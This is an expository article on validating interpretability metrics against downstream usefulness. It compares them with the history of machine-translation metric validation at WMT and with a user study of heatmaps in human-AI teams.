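# Validating interpretability metrics against downstream utility

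## What interpretability metrics measure and why they need validating

Interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to find out what a neural network has learned and why it behaves as it does. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers, which a training procedure sets through repeated small corrections on example data. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of the field, notes that people specify how such a network learns but not what it learns.

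People usually want an explanation of a model for some further purpose, such as finding the fault behind a wrong answer, predicting what the model will do on a new input, editing a fact it has stored, or steering its behaviour. Testing whether a method helps with any of this is slow and often needs human participants, so researchers mostly rank methods by automatic scores that are quick to compute. A score used this way is a proxy metric, and the outcome it stands in for is the target measure. A validation study measures both on the same items and reports how well they agree.

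### What the methods produce

Many methods produce an attribution map, a heatmap marking the parts of an input that mattered to the model's output. If a classifier labels a photograph "dog", the map may highlight the animal or the grass. Other methods identify a location inside the network. Causal tracing, for example, looks for where a network holds a fact by restoring parts of its internal state and checking whether the correct answer returns.

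A sparse autoencoder (SAE) produces a list of features. It is a separate network trained to represent a model's internal activity using only a few of its many thousands of features at a time, in the hope that each feature matches one concept. Finally, a language model can write explanations of neurons or features. It reads the passages on which a neuron or feature is most active and writes a short description, such as "references to the 1980s" (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025, *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*).

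Nobody can look up the right answer for any of these. A person can check whether a photograph contains a dog, but whether the network relied on the dog or the grass depends on the network's internal computation. We can inspect every number in that computation, but we have no reference that lists what the numbers mean. Single neurons are a poor guide because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things.

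In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning. They call it dangerous to conflate the two, because a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. People can judge plausibility directly, but the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that faithfulness has no directly observable gold standard.

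An experiment in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (Wang and Wang, 2022) illustrates how badly a sensible-looking heatmap can misrepresent what a model responds to. Wang and Wang took an image classifier with random, untrained weights, which was right about 0.1% of the time, and altered the test images in ways too small for a person to see. The untrained network then classified 99.96% of them correctly. Its heatmaps looked far less sensible than those of a trained network, but it was responding to something no person would recognise, so a sensible-looking heatmap would have been wrong.

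### The families of metric

Annotation-overlap metrics measure the plausibility of an attribution map by comparing it with human annotations of the same input. For example, the Pointing Game score is the share of images in which the pixel with the highest attribution falls on the annotated object.

Removal metrics are meant to measure faithfulness. Researchers delete parts of the input and record how far the model's score for its original answer falls from s(x), its value on the full input. Comprehensiveness is s(x) minus the score after removing the parts that the explanation marks as important, so a large drop counts in the explanation's favour. Sufficiency is s(x) minus the score when only those parts remain, so a small drop is good.

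Causal-effect metrics apply the same idea to components inside the network. The researcher switches off, restores or overwrites a component and measures the change in the output.

Reconstruction error measures how much of a model's internal activity an SAE fails to reproduce. Researchers often report it as explained variance, where 0 is no better than always guessing the average and 1 is perfect reconstruction.

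The description score tests a written description of a feature by giving it to a language model, which predicts where the feature is active in some text. The score reflects how well the predictions match the real activity. Feldhus and Kopf report that in the study that introduced the method, only about 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons in the language model GPT-2 XL had descriptions that scored 0.8 or more. They also point out that the predictor is an opaque model, so a high score may reflect the predictor's skill at guessing patterns as much as the quality of the description.

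### Why agreement between metrics is weak evidence

Checking one metric against another can't replace checking it against known correct explanations, because two metrics can rest on the same assumption. All removal metrics assume that a network's response to a damaged input shows how it processed the intact one. Wang and Wang tested this by masking pixels in the order given by several attribution methods, and also at random. Early in the test, random masking lowered the classifier's score faster than masking guided by Grad-CAM, a widely used heatmap method. Methods that mark scattered pixels also did better throughout than methods that mark connected regions. The metric therefore partly reflects how much the damaged images differ from those the network was trained on. A second removal metric would have the same flaw, so it would tend to confirm the first.

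Published comparisons show this kind of clustering. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024) reports that metrics that perturb pixels step by step tend to rank methods similarly. *DocXEval* (2026), a study of models that read documents, found strong correlations among five faithfulness metrics, while infidelity (defined below) and monotonicity correlated with none of the others. The five may agree because they measure faithfulness correctly or because several of them remove or replace parts of the input, and the correlations are consistent with both explanations.

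Metrics from different families can also mislead at the same time. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained ordinary SAEs and weakened versions in which they fixed a key component at random values or kept it close to them. If the usual metrics showed whether an SAE had learned meaningful features, the weakened versions should have scored much worse.

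| Metric | Partly random SAE | Fully trained SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction (explained variance) | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Description score | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Finding given concepts in single features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Causal editing | 0.73 | 0.72 |

In a companion test on artificial data with 3,200 known features of varying frequency, SAEs reached an explained variance of about 0.71, yet three of the four designs recovered only 7–9% of the true features, while the fourth recovered 43%. These results show that even four good scores together leave open whether trained SAEs learn anything. They don't prove that trained SAEs learn nothing, since the rest of each crippled SAE still learned from data.

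Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomised the language model instead of the SAE. In many settings, SAEs applied to a model with random weights got description and reconstruction scores close to those for the trained model, though the scores differed more in smaller models. One possible cause is that language already has a sparse structure, which a random network passes along and both kinds of metric pick up. Heap and colleagues acknowledge that the SAE may be describing the random network correctly. But neither metric detected that the trained model's features grew more abstract in later layers, while the random networks' features stayed tied to single words.

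Disagreement between metrics is no easier to resolve. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (Chan, Kong and Liang, 2022) gives an example in which four attribution methods are applied to a one-sentence film review. LIME ranks first and word omission last on one removal metric, but the two swap places on sufficiency. The two metrics order five of the six pairs of methods in opposite ways.

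Metrics can disagree even without measurement noise. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) constructed an example in which every quantity is exact. A model has four on-off inputs and a score of 20 when all are on. Switching off each input alone lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1, respectively. They compared three explanations on sufficiency, comprehensiveness and infidelity, which is the squared error between the changes an explanation predicts and the changes that occur.

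| Inputs the explanation ranks highest | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation scores best on one metric. The first perfectly predicts the effect of every single-input change but comes last on the other two metrics. All three metrics are legitimate interpretations of "accurately reflects the model", and the arithmetic gives no reason to prefer one.

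To choose among the metrics, Chan and colleagues measured how often each one scores a real method's explanation above randomly assigned importance values. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness did best. But the test is valid only if the real methods are more faithful than chance, which is part of what the metrics were supposed to establish. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2019) applied reliability measures from psychological testing to metrics for image heatmaps and found that these metrics can be statistically unreliable, which makes the resulting rankings of methods untrustworthy.

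The grounds for choosing a metric must therefore come from outside the metrics. According to Shanklin and colleagues, they can be legal or institutional. For example, American lenders must give applicants the principal reasons for a refusal, and the rules for those notices support some choices of metric but don't settle others. When the purpose is to debug, edit or steer a model, the grounds can be experimental, because researchers can measure whether explanations with better scores work better for that purpose.

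### Three kinds of evaluation, and current practice

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sorts evaluations into three types by how close they are to real use. Application-grounded evaluation measures how well real users do the real task, such as doctors making diagnoses, with the help of explanations. An important baseline is how much explanations written by people would help. Human-grounded evaluation simplifies the task so that lay people can take part. They might predict the model's output from an input and an explanation, or work out what would have to change to produce a different output. Functionally-grounded evaluation uses a formal score and no human experiment. The metrics described above are of this type.

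Doshi-Velez and Kim thought formal scores most appropriate once human experiments had validated the kind of model being scored, and acceptable for immature methods or where human experiments would be unethical. They found the link between the levels of evaluation missing, and listed as an open problem "What proxies are best for what real-world applications?" They imagined a large table with a row for each real task, a column for each method and the measured performance in each cell. Researchers could use it to learn which methods suit which tasks, but each cell would require an experiment. They also expected needs to differ between uses. A decision at a hospital bedside allows seconds for an explanation that a scientist might study for days, so a proxy that works for one use may fail for another.

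They assume in their scheme that the final test involves a person, but some uses don't require one. For example, a program can check whether an edit changed the fact a model outputs. In those cases, the target measure is fairly easy to obtain, so there is less justification for relying on an unvalidated proxy.

Nine years later, researchers still complain that this link is missing. *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026), a position paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), examined 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences. It dates the papers to 2023 and 2024, though its breakdown also includes one 2025 meeting. Some 77% proposed a new method and 56% claimed to test faithfulness, but only 11% claimed to include a user study. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, classified the papers. Its answers matched manual ones for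 88% of the pairs checked, but the check covered only 25 paper-question pairs across 20 questions. The true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 96% with such a small sample, so the percentages are approximate. Still, such errors probably don't explain the gap between 56% and 11%.

The counts also record what papers claim, regardless of the quality of the work. By the same method, 76% of papers claimed a concrete downstream benefit, such as debugging a model. Evidence that a method helped once does not show that its metric score predicted the benefit.

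Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used methods for explaining already trained models. To check that explanations were correct, 35.3% said they had used a quantitative metric, 44.1% had compared the explanations with expert knowledge and 11.8% had run a user study, while 44.1% said they had not known how to check explanation quality. Still, 76.5% said the methods had helped moderately or significantly. Moshkovitz and colleagues infer that practitioners ignore metrics because nobody has shown that the metrics matter to their work, and propose validating each metric against a specific task. The inference is reasonable but goes beyond their data, because they did not ask why people avoided metrics and about 70% of the respondents were academics.

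### Measuring how well a metric tracks its target

A validation study usually reports its result as a correlation coefficient. Three coefficients are in common use, and machine translation researchers, who have long tested automatic metrics against human judgments, use them too. Suppose four interpretability methods have the following scores on a metric, and engineers then use each method to look for 100 known faults.

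| Method | Metric score | Faults found | Rank by metric | Rank by faults found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 50 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 0.4 | 52 | 3 | 3 |
| C | 0.6 | 90 | 2 | 1 |
| D | 0.8 | 60 | 1 | 2 |

Pearson's correlation measures how closely the points fit a straight line. For each method, we multiply the difference between its metric score and the average score by the difference between the number of faults found and the average number found. We then add up these products and divide by the square root of the product of the two sums of squared differences. Here that gives 6.8 / √(0.2 × 1028), or about 0.47. The value is modest because C lies far above any line through the other points.

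Spearman's correlation is Pearson's correlation computed on the ranks, so the size of the gaps between scores doesn't matter. Without ties it equals 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a method's two ranks and n is the number of methods. The ranks of C and D each differ by one place, so the correlation is 1 − 12/60 = 0.80.

Kendall's tau is the share of method pairs that appear in the same order in both rankings, minus the share that appear in opposite orders. Of the six pairs here, only C and D are reversed, so tau is 5/6 − 1/6, or about 0.67.

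Tau converts into pairwise accuracy, a, which is the share of pairs that the metric and the target measure put in the same order. Without ties, the remaining 1 − a of the pairs are in the wrong order, so tau = a − (1 − a) = 2a − 1, and a = (1 + tau)/2. A tau of 0 means 50% of pairs are correct, the same as tossing a coin, and a tau of 0.4 means 70%. In the example, (1 + 0.67)/2 is about 0.83, or five pairs out of six. If tied pairs are included in the total, the formula counts each one as half correct.

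Rank coefficients give mistakes the same weight wherever they occur in the ranking, which can hide their practical effect. An engineer who trusts this metric picks D and finds 60 faults, when C would have found 90. If the metric had reversed A and B instead, Spearman and Kendall would be unchanged, but the engineer would have picked C, the best method.

With only four methods, a high correlation can also easily arise by chance. Four methods can be ordered in 24 ways, and 4 of those give a tau of at least 0.67, so a metric that ranked methods at random would do this well one time in six. Researchers can gain precision by repeating the comparison. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) ranks four methods within each of 1,040 combinations of dataset, model and data split, and averages the Spearman correlations between a new metric and established ones. The average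 is 0.45 for faithfulness correlation and 0.43 for infidelity, both established metrics. Pooling the same data in other ways gives different results, so a coefficient means little unless readers know whether each data point is a single input, a layer, a trained tool or a whole method. And because this comparison is between proxy metrics, even a correlation of 1 would not show that either one predicts anything an engineer could use.

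## How machine translation metrics were validated

Machine translation researchers have been checking automatic scores against human judgments for more than twenty years. The scores are their proxy metrics, and the target measure is usually human ratings of the same translations. The researchers have had to correct their validation methods several times, and most of the faults they found could also affect a study validating an interpretability metric.

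### BLEU and its critics

Papineni and colleagues introduced BLEU in 2002, and it was the standard metric for many years. BLEU compares a system's output with reference translations written by people, counting how many of the output's one-, two-, three- and four-word runs also occur in a reference. *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research* (Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn, 2006) works through an example sentence about a man's transfer to Miami. Counting punctuation marks as words, 15 of the output's 18 words occur in the references, as do 10 of its 17 two-word runs, 5 of its 16 three-word runs and 3 of its 15 four-word runs. BLEU is normally the geometric mean of these shares, here (15/18 × 10/17 × 5/16 × 3/15)^(1/4), or about 0.42. It also penalizes output shorter than the references, because a system could otherwise score well by producing only a few safe words.

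This calculation does not test meaning, so the case for BLEU rested on correlation with human judgement. Papineni and colleagues showed that BLEU's ranking of five Chinese-to-English systems correlated with human judges' ranking, and that its scores distinguished human translations from machine ones. Researchers then began to tune their systems to maximise BLEU and to claim better translations based on BLEU alone.

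Callison-Burch and colleagues criticized this practice with an argument about word order and two counterexamples. The Miami output can be split into eight pieces at the points where a two-word run matches no reference. Shuffling the pieces can't lower the score, so at least 8! = 40,320 orderings score as well as the original, including one that begins "which will he was, when taken". Some outputs in a 2005 evaluation had more than 10^73 such orderings, which human judges would not all rate equally.

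The first counterexample is one of the seven Arabic-to-English entries in the same 2005 evaluation, run by the American standards institute NIST. It ranked first in the human ratings but only sixth on BLEU. BLEU accounted for 14% of the variation in judges' ratings of how much meaning the translations preserved when this entry was included, and 87% when it was excluded. English speakers had produced the entry by choosing among machine-translated phrases and editing the result, whereas the other six came from automatic systems of one type, most of them tuned on BLEU.

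Callison-Burch and colleagues then tested whether BLEU could also underrate a fully automatic system. They compared Systran, which translates by hand-written rules, with a statistical system deliberately weakened by training it on 1/64 of the data, so that its BLEU score was only slightly higher than Systran's. Three judges rated 300 sentences from each and found Systran far better than its BLEU score implied. This suggests that a metric's correlation with human judgments on one kind of system may not hold for another. Callison-Burch and colleagues concluded that BLEU was suitable for tracking changes to one system or comparing similar systems, but not for comparing systems that work in different ways.

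### The yearly metrics task

The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) has organised a public comparison of metrics every year since about 2007. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, describe the 2025 round, which went as follows:

1. The organisers chose source texts and collected translations of them from about 20 systems for each of 16 language pairs. Professional translators wrote references for 14 of the pairs.
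2. Human annotators rated the translations. For most language pairs they marked the errors in each one and then placed it on a scale from 0 to 100, where 33 meant "flawed" and 66 meant "good".
3. Developers ran their metrics on the same translations. Including baselines and general-purpose language models, there were 48 metrics.
4. The organisers calculated how well each metric's scores agreed with the human ratings and ranked the metrics accordingly.

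Agreement can be measured on each system's average over the whole test (system-level) or on individual sentences or paragraphs (segment-level). Suppose systems A and B translate the same four sentences.

| Sentence | People: A | People: B | Metric: A | Metric: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 70 | 60 | 65 |
| 2 | 90 | 50 | 90 | 45 |
| 3 | 60 | 70 | 70 | 65 |
| 4 | 70 | 50 | 60 | 65 |
| Average | 75 | 60 | 70 | 60 |

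The metric and people both rate A higher overall, so the metric is right at the system level. But it agrees with people about which translation is better for only one of the four sentences, sentence 2. A metric could also be right by small margins on three sentences but wrong by a large enough margin on the fourth to rank the wrong system first. A company choosing a translation system needs system-level agreement, while a reader deciding whether to trust one translation needs segment-level agreement. Interpretability has the same distinction between choosing a method and trusting one of its explanations.

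### Faults in the procedure and their repairs

WMT first used Spearman's rank correlation, but many systems were almost equally good, and Spearman's penalised metrics heavily for ordering them differently from the judges. In 2014 WMT switched to Pearson's correlation, which accounts for the size of the differences but is very sensitive to outliers.

*Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) showed how much outlier systems affected metrics' correlations with human ratings in the 2019 round. YiSi-2, a metric that compares a translation with its source text instead of a reference, had a correlation of 0.92 across the 22 English–German systems. Without the two outliers, the correlation was −0.01. YiSi-2 had correctly given the worst system a low score, but its scores for the rest were unrelated to their quality. An outlier can also make a good metric look worse. For Gujarati–English,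 BLEU's correlation rose from 0.83 to 0.97 when one badly scored system was removed.

Mathur and colleagues proposed leaving out any system whose human rating is more than 2.5 median absolute deviations from the median. The median absolute deviation here is the median distance from the median, multiplied by 1.483. They based the rule on human ratings alone because a system that people and the metric score very differently is evidence about the metric and should stay in.

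Mathur and colleagues also found that correlations over a few systems are very unstable. For German–English, BLEU correlated perfectly with human ratings for the systems ranked second to fifth, but the correlation was −1 for the top four, even though the two groups share three systems. They found similar instability in small groups at every level of quality, not only among the best systems, where organisers had worried that metrics fail.

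Researchers mostly use metrics to decide which of two systems is better, and a correlation doesn't directly show how often those decisions are correct. When two systems' BLEU scores differed significantly but by less than three points, people saw no significant difference in quality for more than half of the system pairs. Published improvements were typically one or two points. Five metrics with quite different designs also shared many errors, and over half of the wrong decisions from each metric were made by all five.

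In *To Ship or Not to Ship*, Kocmi, Federmann and colleagues (2021) scored each metric by its pairwise accuracy, which is how often it agreed with human ratings about which of two systems was better. This also made it easier to pool results across languages, because a one-point difference on some metrics means different things in different language pairs. Their data came from Microsoft's own evaluations and contained 2.3 million human judgments of 4,380 systems.

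| System pairs included | Number of pairs | COMET | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3,344 | 83.4% | 74.6% |
| People saw a significant difference | 1,717 | 96.5% | 88.2% |
| The difference was significant but not overwhelming | 541 | 90.6% | 74.3% |

COMET is a neural network trained on earlier human ratings. Both metrics are much more accurate without the near-equal pairs, but BLEU's 88.2% depends heavily on easy cases. On the closer comparisons in the last row, BLEU is wrong about a quarter of the time. Accuracy also varied with the type of text. On 78 significantly different pairs tested on parliamentary discussions, COMET reached 93.6% and BLEU 61.5%.

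All these figures treat the human ratings as correct, but the ratings had faults. Many came from crowd workers, who could miss subtle differences between good translations. Freitag and colleagues argued in 2021 for Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), in which professional translators mark each error and record its type and severity. A minor error typically takes 1 point off the score and a major error takes off 5, so a translation with one major and two minor errors gets −7. *Remedy* (2025), a paper on learning a metric from human preferences, calls MQM the highest-quality form of assessment. In 2025, WMT used full MQM for two language pairs and a simpler scheme, which doesn't ask annotators to classify errors, for the other fourteen.

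Expert annotation made ties common, because every translation without a marked error scores 0. Most metrics give decimal scores that almost never tie. If a metric gives two error-free translations 0.91 and 0.90, a measure that ignores metric ties will count the metric as wrong whichever translation it ranks first. In 2023, Deutsch and colleagues proposed giving metrics credit for correct ties as well as correct orderings, and counting score differences below a chosen margin as ties. With a margin of 0.02, the metric in the example would get credit. But if the margin is too large, the metric loses credit for small differences that are real.

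WMT's segment-level measure now uses this method and compares only translations of the same source segment, so that a metric can't score well just by predicting which texts are hard to translate. To check for such shortcuts, the organisers enter "sentinel" metrics that lack essential information. One receives only the source text, so it gives all translations of a segment the same score and is counted as correct only where human ratings also tie. In 2025 it scored 0.193 on a scale from 0 to 1.

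Pairwise accuracy has a related weakness at the system level, since it treats a negligible difference between two systems like a large one. WMT therefore adopted soft pairwise accuracy, which Thompson and colleagues introduced in 2024. For each pair of systems, a statistical test gives one p-value from the human ratings and another from the metric's scores. The p-value is near 0 if the first system is clearly better, near 1 if the second is, and about 0.5 if they are rated about the same. The metric scores 1 − |p(human) − p(metric)| on each pair, and its final score is the average over all pairs.

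Suppose the p-values are 0.45 for people and 0.55 for the metric. They point in opposite directions, so ordinary pairwise accuracy is 0, but neither shows a real difference, so the soft version is 0.90. If the values are 0.01 and 0.45, ordinary accuracy is 1, but the soft version is 0.56 because people found a clear difference and the metric did not. Switching between the two measures in 2025 changed no metric's average by more than 0.033, but the soft version separated the metrics into 20 statistically distinct groups instead of 10.

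A newer problem is that some developers train translation systems to score well on particular metrics. Lavie and colleagues repeated their analysis using only systems unlikely to have been trained this way. COMET-22's system-level score rose from 0.709 to 0.770, while BLEU's went from 0.770 to 0.769, so BLEU lost its lead. The same problem could affect sparse autoencoders, since their training directly minimises reconstruction error, one of the metrics researchers use to judge them.

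### Recent results

Even after these repairs, no single metric was best in the 2025 results. The table gives averages over the 14 language pairs that had references.

| Metric | Basis of the score | System level | Segment level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | General language model, asked for a rating | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| Claude 4 | General language model, asked for a rating | 0.833 | 0.352 |
| YiSi-1 | Similarity of meaning to the reference | 0.791 | 0.558 |
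| BLEU | Word runs shared with the reference | 0.770 | 0.543 |
| COMET-22 | Network trained on human ratings | 0.709 | 0.539 |
| Sentinel | Sees only the translation | 0.572 | 0.494 |

GPT-4.1 was among the best metrics for ranking systems. At the segment level, where metrics rank individual translations, it did slightly worse than a sentinel metric that never saw the source text. Old metrics that compare a translation with its reference also overtook the trained metrics that had led at this level in recent years. Lavie and colleagues could not fully explain this change in the rankings. The 2025 test had longer and harder texts than before, fewer segments per language pair, and more languages. A metric's rank evidently depends on the test material as well as on the metric.

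They also estimated that a BLEU difference of 0.87 gives 80% confidence that the difference is statistically significant on BLEU itself, but that it takes a difference of 3.0 to give the same confidence that people's ratings differ significantly. Repeating a measurement until a difference in the metric is reliable therefore doesn't show that people would rate the translations differently.

Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, suggest judging metrics by how much human work they save instead of how well they replace it. Suppose people rate 100 segments translated by systems A and B, and A leads by 4 points on average. The metric puts A ahead by 6 points on those segments and by 5 on thousands of unrated ones. According to the metric, then, the rated segments favoured A by 1 point more than the rest did, so we lower the human estimate from 4 to 3.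 Any constant bias in the metric cancels out because it affects both of the metric's averages. The full method also multiplies the metric's scores by a factor that makes the estimate as precise as possible.

When unrated segments far outnumber rated ones, the share of human ratings saved is approximately r², where r is the Pearson correlation, across segments, between the two systems' difference in human score and their difference in metric score. The proposed measure is the average of r² over all pairs of systems. A value of 0.4 means that about 600 rated segments give the same precision as 1,000 would without the metric. The saving falls quickly as the correlation weakens, and an r of 0.3 saves only 9%. Because r is squared, even a metric that is consistently wrong can save ratings.

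Gao and colleagues tested the method on six WMT datasets. When they used the GEMBA metric alone, 95% confidence intervals contained the true difference only about 30% of the time. Combining GEMBA with human ratings brought this close to 95%, and the intervals were still narrower than with human ratings alone. The new measure also distinguished more metrics than soft pairwise accuracy did. However, it describes how useful a metric is to people who continue collecting human ratings, so a high value does not justify using the metric alone. With few ratings, the standard significance test for the combined method can report too many false differences.

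### From human ratings to practical use

When a translation will be used for another task, human ratings of it are themselves a proxy for how well it serves that task. Moghe, Sherborne and colleagues (2022), in *Extrinsic Evaluation of Machine Translation Metrics*, tested whether metrics could predict success at querying a flight database, answering questions about a passage and tracking what a user wants in a conversation. For example, if a Chinese speaker's request for Jamaican food in Cambridge is translated as a request for a good meal in Jamaica, a program using the translation will search for restaurants in the wrong country.

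Researchers took programs trained on English and ran them on professionally prepared English sentences, then on machine translations of the same sentences from other languages. They kept only the cases in which the program was right on the original English, so that they could attribute any failure to the translation. For each of nine metrics, they chose a threshold on separate data and used it to classify translations as good or bad. They then measured how well these classifications matched the program's success or failure using Matthews correlation, which is 1 for perfect classification and about 0 for guessing.

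| Task | Lowest of nine metrics | Highest of nine metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Querying a database | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| Answering questions | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| Tracking a conversation | 0.07 | 0.26 |

Moghe and colleagues call any value below 0.3 negligible. Most metrics beat random guessing, but none was reliable enough to flag bad translations for a program. The test is demanding because it concerns single segments and counts an answer as wrong unless it matches exactly, so a program may fail on an accurate translation whose wording is unfamiliar. The results don't show that the same metrics would fail to identify the more useful of two translation systems.

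*How Far Can Machine Translation Quality Take You?* (Mohammed, Naszadi and Niculae, 2026) compared whole systems. Four systems translated 360 short English texts, each about one person, into Arabic, Russian and Romanian, and native speakers were asked how many people each translation mentioned. A translation that switches the person's gender halfway through can make one person look like two. EuroLLM 22B had the highest average score, 83.4, on COMETQE, a metric that needs no reference translation, and readers counted correctly for 78.4% of its translations. Gemma 3 12B averaged 82.5 on the metric, but readers counted correctly for 88.0% of its translations. Llama 3.1 8B scored almost six points below EuroLLM on the metric, yet its 77.6% on the count was nearly the same. Four systems provide only weak evidence about the correlation in general, but a user who chose by COMETQE score would have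 picked the wrong system for this task.

In a second experiment, Mohammed and colleagues had AI agents play a version of the board game Diplomacy, in which players negotiate before they move. Some agents wrote in English and others in German, French or Arabic, with one of five models translating between them. Over 75 games, COMETQE correlated only weakly with how well the players coordinated. It correlated strongly (−0.93) with whether translations opened with a remark such as "here is the translation", though those remarks had almost no relation to failed moves (0.03). Mistranslating "disarmament" as "armament" had a correlation of 0.34 with conflicts on the board, but only 0.08 with the metric.

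Both studies show that a metric's agreement with ratings doesn't guarantee its agreement with use, as we would expect from the mathematics of correlation. If a metric correlates at 0.7 with ratings, and ratings correlate at 0.7 with usefulness, the correlation between the metric and usefulness can be anywhere from −0.02 to 1, and only measuring usefulness can narrow that range. They used automatic metrics, so neither study shows that human ratings fail to predict usefulness.

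### What interpretability lacks by comparison

At WMT, about 20 systems translate the same texts, and every metric scores the same output. Interpretability has no such shared pool of systems. Researchers usually choose their own models, inputs and small set of methods, so results from different papers are hard to combine.

Interpretability research also has no recurring collection of human judgments. Mathur and colleagues could find the outlier problem because WMT had published its ratings. WMT's repeated rounds also showed that a metric's agreement with human ratings changes as the translation systems change, which a single user study can't reveal. BLEU's correlation with human scores for English and German was different in each year from 2006 to 2016, although BLEU itself hardly changed.

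The lack of an agreed target is harder to fix. Bilingual readers can compare a translation with its source, and translation researchers have broadly accepted their ratings as the standard. Similar ratings of explanations would measure only how plausible the explanations seem, and the right target depends on the purpose. But where a program can check the outcome, as it can for editing, researchers can test a metric directly against its intended use. Translation metrics are

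 validated against human ratings instead, which leaves their practical value uncertain.

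## Overlap with human annotations and the accuracy of human-AI teams

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, made an early direct test of metrics for attribution maps against a practical outcome. They compared three annotation-overlap scores with how accurately people judged whether an image classifier's label was right when shown a heatmap explaining it. The scores were almost unrelated to people's accuracy, though the study's design limits what we can conclude from this.

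### How the overlap metrics work

All three metrics start from a rectangle that a person has drawn around the object in a photograph.

- In the pointing game, a heatmap scores a hit if its brightest point lies inside the rectangle, here with a tolerance of 15 pixels.
- For intersection over union (IoU), researchers keep only the pixels above some brightness threshold. They divide the area that this region shares with the rectangle by the total area the two cover, which gives a value from 0 to 1.
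- For weakly supervised localization, they draw a second rectangle around the bright region and count the heatmap as correct if the two rectangles have an IoU above 0.5.

Suppose the annotator's rectangle around a dog measures 100 by 100 pixels.

| What the heatmap marks | Pointing game | IoU | Localization |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 110 × 110 square containing the whole rectangle | Hit | 0.83 | Correct |
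| A 30 × 30 patch on the dog's ear | Hit | 0.09 | Wrong |
| A 100 × 100 patch of grass away from the dog | Miss | 0 | Wrong |

The first map does best whichever part of the image the classifier uses. But the second map is more faithful if the classifier recognises the breed by its ears, and the third is more faithful if it has learned to associate dogs with grass. *Explaining Object Detectors via Collective Contribution of Pixels* (2024) reports pointing-game scores but warns that they don't measure faithfulness, because a detector may use regions outside the rectangle. Human ratings have the same weakness. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) points out that someone who expects to see the object highlighted may reject a map that correctly exposes a shortcut.

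Researchers still use overlap metrics, which can also disagree with each other. *READ* (2026) introduces an attribution method for video models. A rival method's highest-attribution point falls inside the annotated boxes more often, but the new method puts a larger share of its positive attribution inside them.

### What the teams did

Nguyen and colleagues used ResNet-34, a standard image classifier, with photographs from ImageNet, which covers 1,000 everyday categories, and Stanford Dogs, which covers 120 breeds that most people can't tell apart. Before judging a photograph, participants saw a short definition of the classifier's label and three example photographs. They then saw the photograph with the label and the classifier's confidence score, and answered yes or no to whether the label was right.

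Each participant worked with only one kind of help:

- the confidence score alone
- a heatmap from GradCAM, which uses the network's internal gradients
- a heatmap from Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the pixels that best preserve the classifier's confidence
- a heatmap from a separate network that marks the most noticeable object and ignores the classifier
- the three training images of the predicted class that the classifier represents most similarly

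The 320 lay participants each judged 30 photographs that counted towards the results. The study used 450 photographs from each dataset: 150 that the classifier had labelled correctly, 150 that it had labelled wrongly, and 150 with small alterations designed to make it fail.

| Help in addition to the label | Accuracy on ImageNet | Accuracy on dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence score only | 72.4% | 61.7% |
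| Confidence and GradCAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Confidence and Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Confidence and heatmap that ignores the classifier | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Confidence and three nearest training images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, accuracy did not differ significantly among the three kinds of heatmap, and it was significantly higher with the nearest images than with GradCAM or the heatmap that ignores the classifier. On dogs, accuracy was significantly lower with either Extremal Perturbation or the nearest images than with the confidence score alone. Since two thirds of the labels were wrong, someone who rejected every label would have scored about 67%, more than any group achieved on dogs.

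*Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) follows the rule that a heatmap should beat the best trivial control, not just a random map. The heatmap that ignores the classifier is such a control, and neither attribution method significantly beat it. That control heatmap contains no information about the classifier's reasoning, yet a network trained to find objects could score well on overlap.

Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the nearest images helped more on ImageNet because GradCAM often highlights the main object whether the label is right or wrong. When the classifier labelled a bee-eater as a lorikeet, however, users could see that the real lorikeets in three photographs had a different colour pattern. Overlap metrics can't be applied to nearest images, so they could not have identified the most useful explanation on ImageNet.

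A smaller experiment with 11 machine-learning researchers also favoured the nearest images. The six who used them were right 76.7% of the time, against 68.0% for the five who used GradCAM. The evidence is weak, because a simple significance test on their 330 answers gives a p-value of about 0.08 even if we ignore differences in skill between participants.

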